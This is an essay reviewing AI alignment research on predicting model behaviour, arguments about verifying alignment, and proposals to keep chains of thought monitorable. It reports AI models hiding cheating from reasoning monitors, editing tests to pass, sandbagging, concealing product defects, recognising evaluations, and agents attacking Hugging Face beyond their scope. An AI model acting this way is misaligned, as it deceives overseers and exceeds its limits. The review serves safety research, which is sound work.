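A model's stated preferences may be informative even if the model is poor at estimating how often it breaks a policy. Blandfort and Pawar cite five earlier studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings. One of these, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines whether models' preferences affect what they do. Earlier experiments had usually told the models how to act, so they may have measured obedience instead.

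A model's preferences can affect its effort as well as its opinions. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted at an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. Knowing which recipients a model favoured would have given some basis for predicting how hard it would work.

Preferences are most predictive when the new task closely resembles the one that revealed them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices correctly predicted 94% of the others on average, and at least 89% for every model and topic. Yet, as the title indicates, these preferences failed to work as incentives. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post on the same question, describes testing this by using the outcomes as incentives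 in a competition. It also reports that the models' preferences were mostly similar, with human lives above animal lives and elephants above cockroaches. A ranking that most models share would add little to a prediction based on how other models behave.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related gap between one-off choices and games of strategy, with the models giving more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the one-off choices. All the models appeared to care a lot about the environment when researchers measured their preferences directly, but substantially less when those preferences competed with the demands of a game.

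The way researchers ask questions may account for part of such gaps. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing evaluations rely heavily on forcing a choice between two options, which makes genuine preferences hard to isolate. A model with no real preference between two charities must still name one. If it consistently names the same one, a ranking based on its answers will predict its next forced choice very well, but may be useless for predicting what it does when it isn't forced to choose.

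### Training a model to forecast another

All these methods rely on something a person can understand, such as a test result, an answer or a ranking. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, dropped that requirement. They trained a second network, the forecaster, to predict what a reasoning model would do, based on a single run of that model. The forecaster starts as a copy of the reasoning model and receives the run's prompt, chain of thought and answer.

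One forecaster predicts how likely the model is to give the same answer if it is run again. To make the training data, Levy and colleagues ran each prompt ten times. If the model answered A in seven of the ten runs, each of those seven matches six of the other nine, so the correct forecast for each is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. The other forecaster predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. To measure this, they removed one part at a time and ran the model ten more times without it. A part scores 1 if removing it always changes the answer.

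The main comparison was with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same run and had to predict the same things, but without training on the model being predicted. For Qwen3.5-2B, the table gives rank correlations, which measure how closely the predicted order of the cases matches the actual order.

| Predictor | Same answer again | Effect of removing a part |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
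| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The forecasters also performed better on a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and Levy and colleagues estimate that the forecasters used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The researchers conclude that a chain of thought carries information about future behaviour that an ordinary reading of the text misses.

The paper's own checks support the claim of hidden information in the reasoning for only one of the two tasks. Removing the chain of thought from the OLMo forecaster's input lowered its correlation for repeated answers from 0.57 to 0.32, but barely changed its correlation for the effect of removing part of the prompt, from 0.72 to 0.71. On the second task, the forecaster seems to have learned which parts of a prompt matter from the prompt and the answer, so its success there is weak evidence of hidden information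 in the reasoning.

Behaviour on new kinds of problem was harder to predict. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for OLMo on two datasets and tested them on a third, first without further training and then after up to about 600 steps of training on the new data.

| New data | Same answer again, before → after | Effect of removing a part, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to check against Wikipedia | 0.24 → 0.54 | 0.37 → 0.64 |
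| Logic puzzles | 0.01 → 0.44 | 0.45 → 0.66 |
| Math word problems | 0.12 → 0.19 | 0.65 → 0.85 |

Before the extra training, forecasts of whether the answer would recur were poor on all three, and no better than guessing on the logic puzzles. What the forecaster had learned about OLMo's reasoning on two kinds of problem mostly didn't apply to the third, much as probes of a model's activations can fail when a prompt changes. The forecaster transferred better within one kind of data. When trained on other Wikipedia claims and tested on numerical ones, with no extra training, it scored 0.31 for repeated answers and 0.57 for the effect of removing a part, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude.

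Levy and colleagues also adapted a forecaster to predict whether a hint in the prompt had changed OLMo's answer. On two types of hint that weren't in its training data, the forecaster scored 0.80, slightly above Claude's 0.77. Reading the text works fairly well for detecting the influence of something as conspicuous as a hint.

A forecaster of this kind could help supervise the coding agent by flagging runs whose outcome would probably be different next time. It wouldn't explain why, so a person couldn't tell from the forecast whether the agent had entered a situation where the forecaster no longer works. A new version of the agent could also make the forecaster out of date, and training another would mean running the new version ten times on every prompt, and ten more times for each part removed.

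## The argument from unpredictability to doubt about alignment

Forecasts of a model's behaviour tend to get worse as new situations become less like the tested ones. Some writers conclude from difficulties like this that nobody can be confident an AI system is aligned. The argument has five steps:

1. To call a system aligned is to make a claim about how it will act in situations that nobody has observed yet.
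2. Tests cover only a few of those situations.
3. To extend test results to the rest, people need either a readable and accurate account of the system's reasoning or dispositions that they know to be stable.
4. Opacity deprives them of the account, and discontinuity deprives them of the stable dispositions.
5. Confidence that the system is aligned is therefore unjustified.

The conclusion is about what people have good reason to believe, so a system could still be both opaque and well aligned. The coding agent might never edit another test, even though its developers have no way of knowing this. The argument also doesn't support the belief that an agent is misaligned, because people who can't predict it well enough to call it aligned can't confidently predict that it will turn against its users.

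### Versions of the argument

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. An AI has goal alignment if it tries to accomplish the goal somebody gives it. It has value alignment if it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them even when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Pachocki considers generalisation the fundamental challenge, because smarter systems face situations less and less like those in their training. He says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and people probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

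He sees weaknesses in both main ways of training for alignment. Rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits. Developers can also build on the decent ways of thinking that a model learns in pretraining. But if they train it hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to distort that thinking to justify whatever achieves the goal.

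Pachocki still thinks GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a better-aligned model can still fall short of being aligned well enough, and he says OpenAI's main check, monitoring the chain of thought, is becoming less reliable. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that reading an AI's mind wouldn't be enough, because there is no mature science of how such minds work. Engineers can't identify exactly which mechanisms make a model invent facts, let alone remove them. If an alarm detected a deceptive thought, engineers could train the model until the alarm stopped, but this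 might only teach it to hide the thought.

*But some AIs partly think in English — doesn't that help?* cites an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for writing about cheating stopped writing about it but continued to cheat. It also describes a hypothetical AI that writes only that it will take whichever action scores highest on some measure. If that action involves lying, the AI can lie without mentioning lying.

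These points support the third premise and make it more demanding, since people would have to understand the reasoning as well as read it. But Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a mature AI would have different preferences from its operators and would get more of what it wanted by subverting those operators. This claim doesn't follow from opacity, because it depends on further claims about what training produces and how useful power is.

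Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes the most sweeping claim about what people can know. In his Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he says he has proved that no amount of testing or interpretability research can reliably show that a language model is aligned.

### What an alignment claim covers

Someone might object to the first premise by saying that alignment is a fact about what a system values now, not a prediction. But people care about a system's values largely because of what those values will lead it to do. Pachocki calls value alignment an intrinsic property, yet he describes it by how an AI acts in unfamiliar situations.

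However, a claim of alignment can be limited to certain situations. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. If the coding agent can write only to the file that contains the faulty function, and that restriction holds, nobody has to predict whether it will edit the test.

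Großmann also argues that people should say in advance what they want a system to be aligned with. If they decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm misalignment. A programmer who asks only for a passing test may be annoyed when the agent edits the test, but the request didn't rule that out. A testable claim would be that the agent leaves tests alone unless told to change them.

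### When a few tests are enough

The second premise is true, but a few tests can be enough if people already know how a system makes choices. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify an agent's alignment across infinitely many environments.

A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose a delivery robot always chooses the route with the highest score:

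score = deliveries − k × scratches on the floor

The owner doesn't know k but would accept any value between 2 and 5. The robot turns down two extra deliveries that would cause one extra scratch, so k is at least 2. It accepts five extra deliveries that would cause one extra scratch, so k is at most 5. The owner now knows that the robot will make acceptable trade-offs in every building it enters.

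This works only because the owner knows that the robot always uses a score of this form. If it followed a different rule at night, two questions during the day wouldn't reveal it. Brown and colleagues analysed exact alignment for rational agents and tried approximate tests in simple grid worlds and a driving task. Language models may not choose in such an orderly way. Smolin and Wilder found orderly decisions mostly when they had told the models how to weigh the possible errors.

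Random sampling can also extend test results to untested tasks, even if people know nothing about how a system works. If developers check a random sample of the agent's real tasks, and the agent can't tell which ones they will check, the sample gives a fair estimate of its behaviour on the rest. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a case in which an AI could get away with misbehaviour only because people check few of its tasks, so the unchecked tasks may look exactly like the checked ones. The third premise is therefore too broad, because people need an account of the system's reasoning or evidence of stability only when new situations differ from the tested ones.

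### Trust in human minds

People trust pilots and surgeons without being able to read their brains, but they have reasons to require more of an AI. Humans share a basic design, so someone who wonders how a colleague will react to an insult can imagine their own reaction and will often be roughly right. People also have long records of one another, from a colleague's career to centuries of history about what fear, money and power do to behaviour. Pachocki says that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, so nobody can assume that it will generalise from human principles as a person would.

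Language models have something in common with people, because they learn from human writing. Carlsmith argues that this gives them concepts such as honesty early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motivations. He acknowledges that a model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it.

Models can also build up a track record quickly, since a popular assistant can have more conversations in a day than a person has in a lifetime. But that record describes one version, and developers often replace versions within months. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a rare kind of emergency that would make one pilot in a thousand panic could make every copy fail.

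### Predicting that a chess engine will win

Arvan shows how quickly possibilities multiply with the example of chess, which has more possible games than there are atoms in the universe. But chess also provides an objection to his argument. Anyone can predict that a strong engine will beat a casual player, without knowing which moves it will make or how it chooses them.

This prediction depends on knowing the engine's goal. Its developers built it to win, it has a long record of winning, and the rules limit how it can win. With an AI agent, people may not know the goal. The coding agent's developers can predict fairly confidently that the test will pass, because training rewarded passing tests, but they can't predict from this whether the agent will repair the function or edit the test. A more capable agent would be even more likely to produce a passing test, but the developers still wouldn't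 know how it would make the test pass.

Knowing how developers trained a model gives some evidence about its goals, even if nobody can read its internals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes that, all else being equal, a model is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. For example, if training consistently rewards a model for editing tests so that they pass, developers should expect it to learn the goal of passing tests rather than fixing bugs. But this rule doesn't help much when two goals earn the same reward throughout training. A model may also learn several goals, which could interact in complicated ways in new situations.

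### Too many rules that fit the evidence

Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules. Because infinitely many rules fit any set of tests, he concludes that nobody can know which one a model has learned until it may be too late.

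That date has passed without an AI taking power over humanity, but Arvan could make the same argument with a later one. However, the argument also applies to things that people reasonably trust. Every observation of a bridge fits both the rule that it carries traffic and the rule that it carries traffic until 1 January 2030 and then collapses. Two rules can fit the same evidence without being equally likely, and engineers can have good reason to trust the bridge because they understand its materials and know of nothing that would make it collapse on that date.

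Bayes' rule shows how tests should change people's confidence:

odds after the tests = odds before × (chance of these results if the agent is honest ÷ chance of these results if it is not)

Suppose the developers are 95% sure that the coding agent never edits tests, and they put the other 5% on the possibility that it edits them only when it thinks nobody is checking. If the agent recognises every evaluation, it will leave the tests alone in either case, so the odds in favour of honesty stay at 19 to 1 even after 3,000 clean evaluations.

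Now suppose the developers run ten trials that the agent can't distinguish from unchecked work, and a dishonest agent would edit the test 20% of the time. The chance of ten clean trials is 1 for an honest agent and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, for a dishonest one. If all ten are clean, the odds that the agent is honest rise to about 177 to 1. These ten trials are stronger evidence than the 3,000 because their results depend on whether the agent is honest.

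Arvan's argument is therefore most worrying when there is a plausible reason for a model to behave differently outside the tests. Nothing in ordinary training would favour a rule tied to a particular date, but a rule that depends on whether the model is being watched is more plausible, because models can recognise some evaluations and training may reward whatever looks good to the grader.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) develops this narrower concern by proving that if models can recognise evaluations, an aligned model and a misaligned one may behave identically in any given behavioural test. The result applies when behaviour is the only evidence, so information about a model's training or internals might still help distinguish the two models. Tests also still bound a model's behaviour in the conditions they cover.

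Großmann cites work showing that it is NP-hard to decide whether certain neural networks satisfy an alignment property on every input, so no known method is fast in all cases. For systems that can carry out any computation, no method works in all cases, however long it runs. But these are worst-case results, and people may still be able to verify a particular restricted system.

Arvan's recommendations conflict with his proof. He says people can get adequate behaviour from AI only the way they get it from one another, through police, military and social practices. But those practices help only if people can predict how an AI will respond to them, and infinitely many rules also fit the evidence about its responses. He also says that a misaligned model would probably hide its misalignment until it could cause harm. But if evidence can't support predictions about untested conditions, it can't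 support that prediction.

### Strange motivations that might still be safe

Carlsmith accepts much of the pessimists' description of AI. He thinks it plausible that current methods produce a tangle of strange motivations that happen to lead to rewarded behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI with such motivations would take over the world and turn it into something people would find worthless. Carlsmith thinks this doesn't follow from the strangeness of the motivations. He wrote his reply shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, but was speaking only for himself.

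Carlsmith agrees that small errors in an AI's values could be disastrous if it pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power, which would leave more room for error. He thinks rejecting forbidden actions is more like recognising a cat than like producing the most catlike image possible. Image classifiers don't recognise cats exactly as people do, and specially altered pictures can fool them without fooling a person, but they can still be reliable on new kinds of photo. Producing the most catlike image would be a harsher test of their concept of a cat, because it would involve searching for extreme cases.

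He gives the example of two AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a concept that led to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI can still be safe if the two concepts lead to the same behaviour in the dangerous situations it meets. Even where they don't, it might do something odd rather than catastrophic. People also disagree about what honesty requires in unusual cases, but this doesn't usually stop them from trusting each other.

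Carlsmith also criticises the claim that too many functions fit the training data for machine learning to generalise safely. He thinks this ignores how well models already behave in many new situations. If people treat a chatbot's threats as evidence that alignment is hard, they should treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from an AI's strange motivations that it will be dangerous. It is less effective against the five-step argument, which concludes only that confidence is unjustified. Developers would still have to find out whether schmonesty agrees with honesty where it matters, and Carlsmith says that stranger motivations make this harder to predict. People can test a cat classifier by counting its mistakes on new photos, but they can't safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over. An AI, unlike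 a classifier, might also pretend to be aligned. And an AI that refuses to lie might still find a way to seize power without lying.

The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence on both sides. According to a METR investigation quoted by Großmann, one agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. The agent seems to have been trying to complete a task, which fits Carlsmith's observation in 2025 that misbehaving models mostly pursued goals people could recognise. But it also knowingly broke a limit, and Carlsmith's approach depends on AIs having a strong enough motivation to respect such limits.

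### Where the doubt still matters

The fourth premise is too strong as well, because opacity and discontinuity are matters of degree. Developers have forecast how often some kinds of misbehaviour occur in ordinary use to within a factor of a few. Even Yudkowsky and Soares say it helps that AIs do some of their reasoning in English, because people can sometimes spot warning signs in it.

A weaker form of the argument survives these objections. People should be less confident that a system will act as intended the more a new situation differs from the tested ones and the less other evidence they have about its behavior there. If a failure would be severe and irreversible, they need more confidence than current evidence can usually provide for situations very different from the tested ones.

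This doubt matters less when people can catch and correct mistakes. Suppose the coding agent wrongly edits 1,000 tests in a million tasks, a rate that 3,000 clean trials can't rule out. If reviewers catch every wrong edit and undo each one in ten minutes, the repairs would take about 170 hours. A company might accept that without understanding the agent's reasoning, as long as the tasks stay similar and the reviewers keep checking. The same failure rate would be unacceptable if each failure permanently destroyed a hospital's records.

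The doubt matters much more for agents that have wide access and act without review. Tests of a single agent also don't cover situations that arise in groups, as when the agent at Hugging Face took its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Faults in AI systems that help build their successors could affect systems that nobody has tested yet. Pachocki wants developers to scale AI only as far as their confidence in its safety allows, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards.

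Future systems that are much more capable than people are the hardest case, because they may have options that earlier systems lacked. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still says that relying on such systems to reject power despite having strange motivations "seems extremely dangerous". He has more hope for systems of intermediate ability, because people can restrict their options and check their work more effectively.

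## Proposals for keeping reasoning readable and behaviour stable

Interpretability and model diffing help people study a model as it is. Other proposals would change how developers train or design models, or what they have to prove before continuing.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The simplest proposal is to hide the chain of thought from the grader, the program or model that assigns rewards during training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested the opposite approach. They penalised a model whenever a monitor found something bad in its reasoning, and the model cheated without revealing it in its chain of thought. Developers might be tempted to use such a penalty because the paper also found that GPT-4o could effectively detect cheating by the stronger o3-mini by reading its chain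 of thought.

Suppose the coding agent's grader rewards a passing test but withholds the reward if the chain of thought mentions editing the test. Editing the test without mentioning it then earns the reward every time, whereas an attempt to fix the bug may fail. Training therefore favours unmentioned edits, and the developers lose the evidence they used to catch them.

Hiding the reasoning from graders takes little effort, but developers can easily get it wrong. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes near the end of its training.

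Redwood Research estimates that a process for catching such errors fairly reliably would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Someone could have inspected 100 random samples of what the graders received. If 8% of samples contained the reasoning, the chance that none of those 100 did would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly miss an error affecting fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples. An automated test could cover more cases by changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes.

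Nobody knows how much these errors changed the models. Ryan, one of the Redwood writers, guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly for a reason other than the errors. Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers, so training that improves the answers also affects the reasoning.

The main weakness of hiding a model's reasoning from graders is that training on their grades can still change that reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tested two changes to training that address this problem. Together, the changes gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training, so protecting the reasoning doesn't always reduce performance.

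Hiding the reasoning also does not reward a model for making it informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training with verifiable rewards can increase monitorability without anyone aiming for it, probably because models settle on a narrower range of reasoning patterns. But training on very hard tasks barely increased it, and the models were consistently less monitorable on harder test questions.

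### Rewarding reasoning that carries information

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the chain of thought directly, but for how much it reveals about the output rather than for how good it looks. They measure this with conditional mutual information, which is how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt:

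I(O; Z | X) = average of ln(P(o | x, z) ÷ P(o | x))

Here x is the prompt, z is the chain of thought and o is the output. Suppose the coding agent edits the test in half its runs and repairs the bug in the other half. If its reasoning always makes clear which it will do, seeing that reasoning raises the probability of the actual output from 0.5 to 1, and the information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it writes "I'll make the test pass" in every run, the information is zero.

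To turn this into a reward, the researchers run the model several times on each prompt. They calculate how likely each output is after its own chain of thought and after the others:

reward = [ln(probability after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability after all the reasoning)] ÷ length of the output

Suppose four of eight runs edit the test. The probability of an edit is 0.9 given the reasoning from those four runs and 0.1 given the reasoning from the other four, which averages to 0.5. Before division by length, the reward is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. The reward is capped, which focuses training on the least informative reasoning.

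A model could cheat by inventing a code. If the agent wrote "apple" before every edit to the test and "pear" before every repair, the words would carry as much information as possible, but a person would learn nothing from them. The method therefore penalises changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought. The original agent wouldn't have taken "apple" as a reason to edit the test, so the penalty discourages giving the word that meaning. The method uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so the model isn't trained to get past a particular monitor.

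Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning they had first made less informative. The first was GPT-OSS-120B after training that rewarded short answers. The second was a small Qwen model they had trained to pass the visible tests in coding problems while evading a monitor. The third was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B. Its developers had fine-tuned it on documents that taught it to conceal product defects and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning and could get it shut down. The model began to disguise its reasoning, even though the documents contained no examples of this.

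For the shortened model, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, which wasn't part of this training, it recovered only 24%. These figures depend on another language model's judgement of how complete and readable the reasoning was. The table shows results for the other two models, with and without the penalty against private codes.

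| | Before | After, with penalty | After, without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat the visible tests | 86% | 27% | 11% |
| Correct programs | 11% | 49% | 21% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1% | 37% | 55% |
| Other programs wrongly flagged | 3% | 4% | 20% |
| False denials of product defects | 56% | 25% | 0% |
| False denials that the monitor caught | 40% | 93% | None left to catch |

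With the penalty, the share of all programs that cheated without being caught fell from 85% to 17%. Most of this improvement came from the model cheating less, rather than admitting to it more. When the researchers gave the original Qwen model the new model's reasoning, it wrote correct programs 48% of the time, compared with 12% after its own reasoning. The new training had taught the model to write reasoning that led to honest solutions, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

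The training also helped a model that had not been degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors and an activation probe predicted whether the model's response would be safe 3 to 11 percentage points more accurately, with safe and unsafe responses weighted equally. The training usually made chains of thought longer. In one setting, the original GPT-OSS-120B's average chain of thought on science questions grew from 71 sentences to 115, while its accuracy hardly changed.

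The method rewards information about what the model will do, but that information may not explain why. "I'll edit the test" predicts the edit perfectly, but a reader can't tell from it whether the agent would do the same with a different test. If the agent made the same edit in every run, there would be no uncertainty to reduce, so a false explanation would get the same reward as a true one. Anwar and colleagues haven't yet shown that the gains survive further training or occur in stronger agents whose reasoning became uninformative on its own.

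### Smaller models and less hidden computation

Developers could also choose designs that require more written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that writes more can often replace a larger one. The researchers trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. OpenAI calls the downside of switching to the smaller model a monitorability tax.

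The tax includes a small loss of capability and more computing power for each answer. The computing power needed per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a model one fifth as large that writes 15 times as much text would use about three times as much. It might also take longer to answer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out. The researchers trained each model only once and compared capability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the size of the tax in other work is uncertain. The option is also unavailable for tasks that no smaller model can do.

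A cheaper alternative is to ask a model about its work afterwards, for example whether it did anything "sketchy". In preliminary results, OpenAI found that this improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before answering the follow-up question, and monitors that saw only the answer gained less. Developers can save these questions for suspicious cases.

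Other proposals would limit hidden computation itself. The looping reported in GPT-6 Astra adds steps inside the network. A more extreme design, often called neuralese, would pass lists of activations from one step to the next instead of words. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, focuses on designs that have no chain of thought. A companion post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, calls these the most worrying threat to monitoring because activations are hard to interpret. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes the reverse of looping. A model would learn to cut its forward passes short on easy tokens so that it has to write out more of its reasoning. The researchers expect this to help but were still looking for collaborators to develop it.

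A fixed ban on looping could forbid a harmless design and miss a new one that is just as opaque. In a discussion of *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant instead favours a gate that would let developers continue only if they could still audit their model, through its chain of thought, interpretability or another method. If a design change made the audit fail, they could reverse it. However, somebody would have to decide which audits are good enough, and there is currently no way to show that an audit has found everything important.

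### One character for every context

Readable reasoning helps people notice a change in behaviour, but it doesn't prevent one. Character training aims to make a model act on the same values in every situation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. If training works as intended, people could also predict the model's behaviour from such a short, readable document. Researchers could test this by measuring how much better people predict Claude's choices after reading the constitution.

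The approach fits Anthropic's persona selection model, which treats the assistant as one of many characters a language model can simulate. On this view, developers need to select and strengthen a good character rather than teach the right response to every situation. *A case for model persona research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that personas are an especially practical way to influence how models behave in situations unlike their training.

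Some evidence suggests that character carries over from one context to another. Even *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical essay, accepts that examples of helpfulness have made Claude helpful in many contexts. Emergent misalignment also suggests that a little training can affect a model's whole character, though in that case for the worse. But the model that MacDiarmid and co-authors trained became safe in chat and stayed misaligned in agentic tasks, so good values don't always carry over. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

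If a constitution gives bad guidance on some question, a model that follows it consistently will make the same mistake whenever that question comes up. The mistake would at least be easier to predict and find.

The essay's main objection is that a good character may not survive much more reinforcement learning. It gives the example of a robot fetching coffee when a baby is in the way. A kind character wouldn't think of kicking the baby aside, and if it did, it would reject the idea. Character affects both which actions a model considers and which one it chooses. Reinforcement learning changes both processes to improve performance, and nothing guarantees that it will preserve kindness.

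The essay predicts that this will become fatal once a model is far more intelligent than people. Human writing contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence for the model to imitate, and training on mathematics and programming differs greatly from how people develop their values. The model would therefore have to extend its character to choices no human has faced, and might do so in ways people would reject.

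One commenter replies that motivations strengthened throughout training should mostly persist, because the model won't suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. On this view, a character that turns bad after gaining power was probably bad already and had not had the chance to show it. Another commenter points out that people who became far more intelligent would have no examples to imitate either.

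These replies weaken the claim that failure is certain, but they leave open whether current training preserves character. Developers could investigate this by testing the same values, including on agentic tasks, at many points in a long training run. Stable results would support the approach for models of similar ability, though a model could still learn to recognise the tests.

### Disclosure and repeated testing

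Outsiders can't judge any of these measures without information from developers. One proposal is for developers to publish how well each model performs without a chain of thought, together with the perplexity of its base model. Perplexity can be measured before the later stages of training, so a sharp improvement could be an early sign that the finished model will need its chain of thought less. But neither measurement is evidence of whether a model hides misbehaviour.

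Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part argument in which developers would first show that a model can't do anything dangerous without its chain of thought, and then show that a monitor could detect any danger that the chain of thought makes possible. The first part becomes harder to establish as models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and a good monitor can't make up for this because the dangerous reasoning might never be written down.

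Shared tests would make developers' claims easier to compare. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI will report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models as long as it remains an important part of its safety strategy. OpenAI also added results for several older models, and it released its tests partly so other companies could report their own results.

Companies would need to share methods of analysis as well as questions. In one OpenAI training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. This happened because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the test counted ordinary mistakes as deliberate ones. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples for each question to check whether the planted material had an effect, and the other 40% to measure monitorability. With this method, too few questions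 remained late in the run to give a reliable score, and the apparent decline disappeared. Making tests public also has a drawback, because later models may learn them in training or recognise them.

Test results should also expire. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk. These triggers could miss a change in behaviour that doesn't affect capabilities. For example, Kaplan's Qwen model behaved much worse with reasoning switched off, even though its weights were the same. A better rule would also require new tests after changes to a model's instructions, tools or reasoning length, but running every test after every small change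 would be expensive. Developers could limit the cost by running a short set of tests after each change and the full set when the results shift.

### Safety cases and legal accountability

A safety case brings such evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument has to state the context it applies to, which is useful for models whose behaviour changes between contexts.

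In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes rigorous arguments harder than in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding the chain of thought from graders, stopping training if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't address deployment.

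OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The main weakness is that developers write and largely judge their own safety cases. Anthropic's training errors show how a company could sincerely claim that graders never saw the reasoning and still be wrong. Outside inspectors would need to examine the training systems as well as the written argument.

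The law gives another reason to preserve readable reasoning. O'Keefe and Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not sacrifice scrutability, people's ability to examine how a system reached its actions, for capability. Just Security explains that prosecutors in criminal cases typically have to prove that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, so a model's unpredictability arguably protects its developers, who can say they didn't know what it would do.

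Written reasoning could help establish what a model was trying to do and what warnings its developer had. If an agent wrote for weeks about bypassing restrictions and its developer kept the records, the developer would find it harder to claim surprise. But courts would have to remember that the text can be incomplete or false. Using it as evidence could also give developers a reason to train models to write harmless-looking reasoning, so the law would need to forbid such training.

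In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to obey human laws. People could then judge an agent's behaviour by a public standard, whether or not they could read its reasoning. They would still need evidence that the agent followed the law when nobody was checking.

### Who bears the cost

The main argument against these limits is that they make careful developers slower or their models less capable. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements delay releases. If one company avoids looping and another uses it to build a better model, customers may move to the second company. The first would then have lost customers without making the most capable systems easier to monitor. The same could happen between countries.

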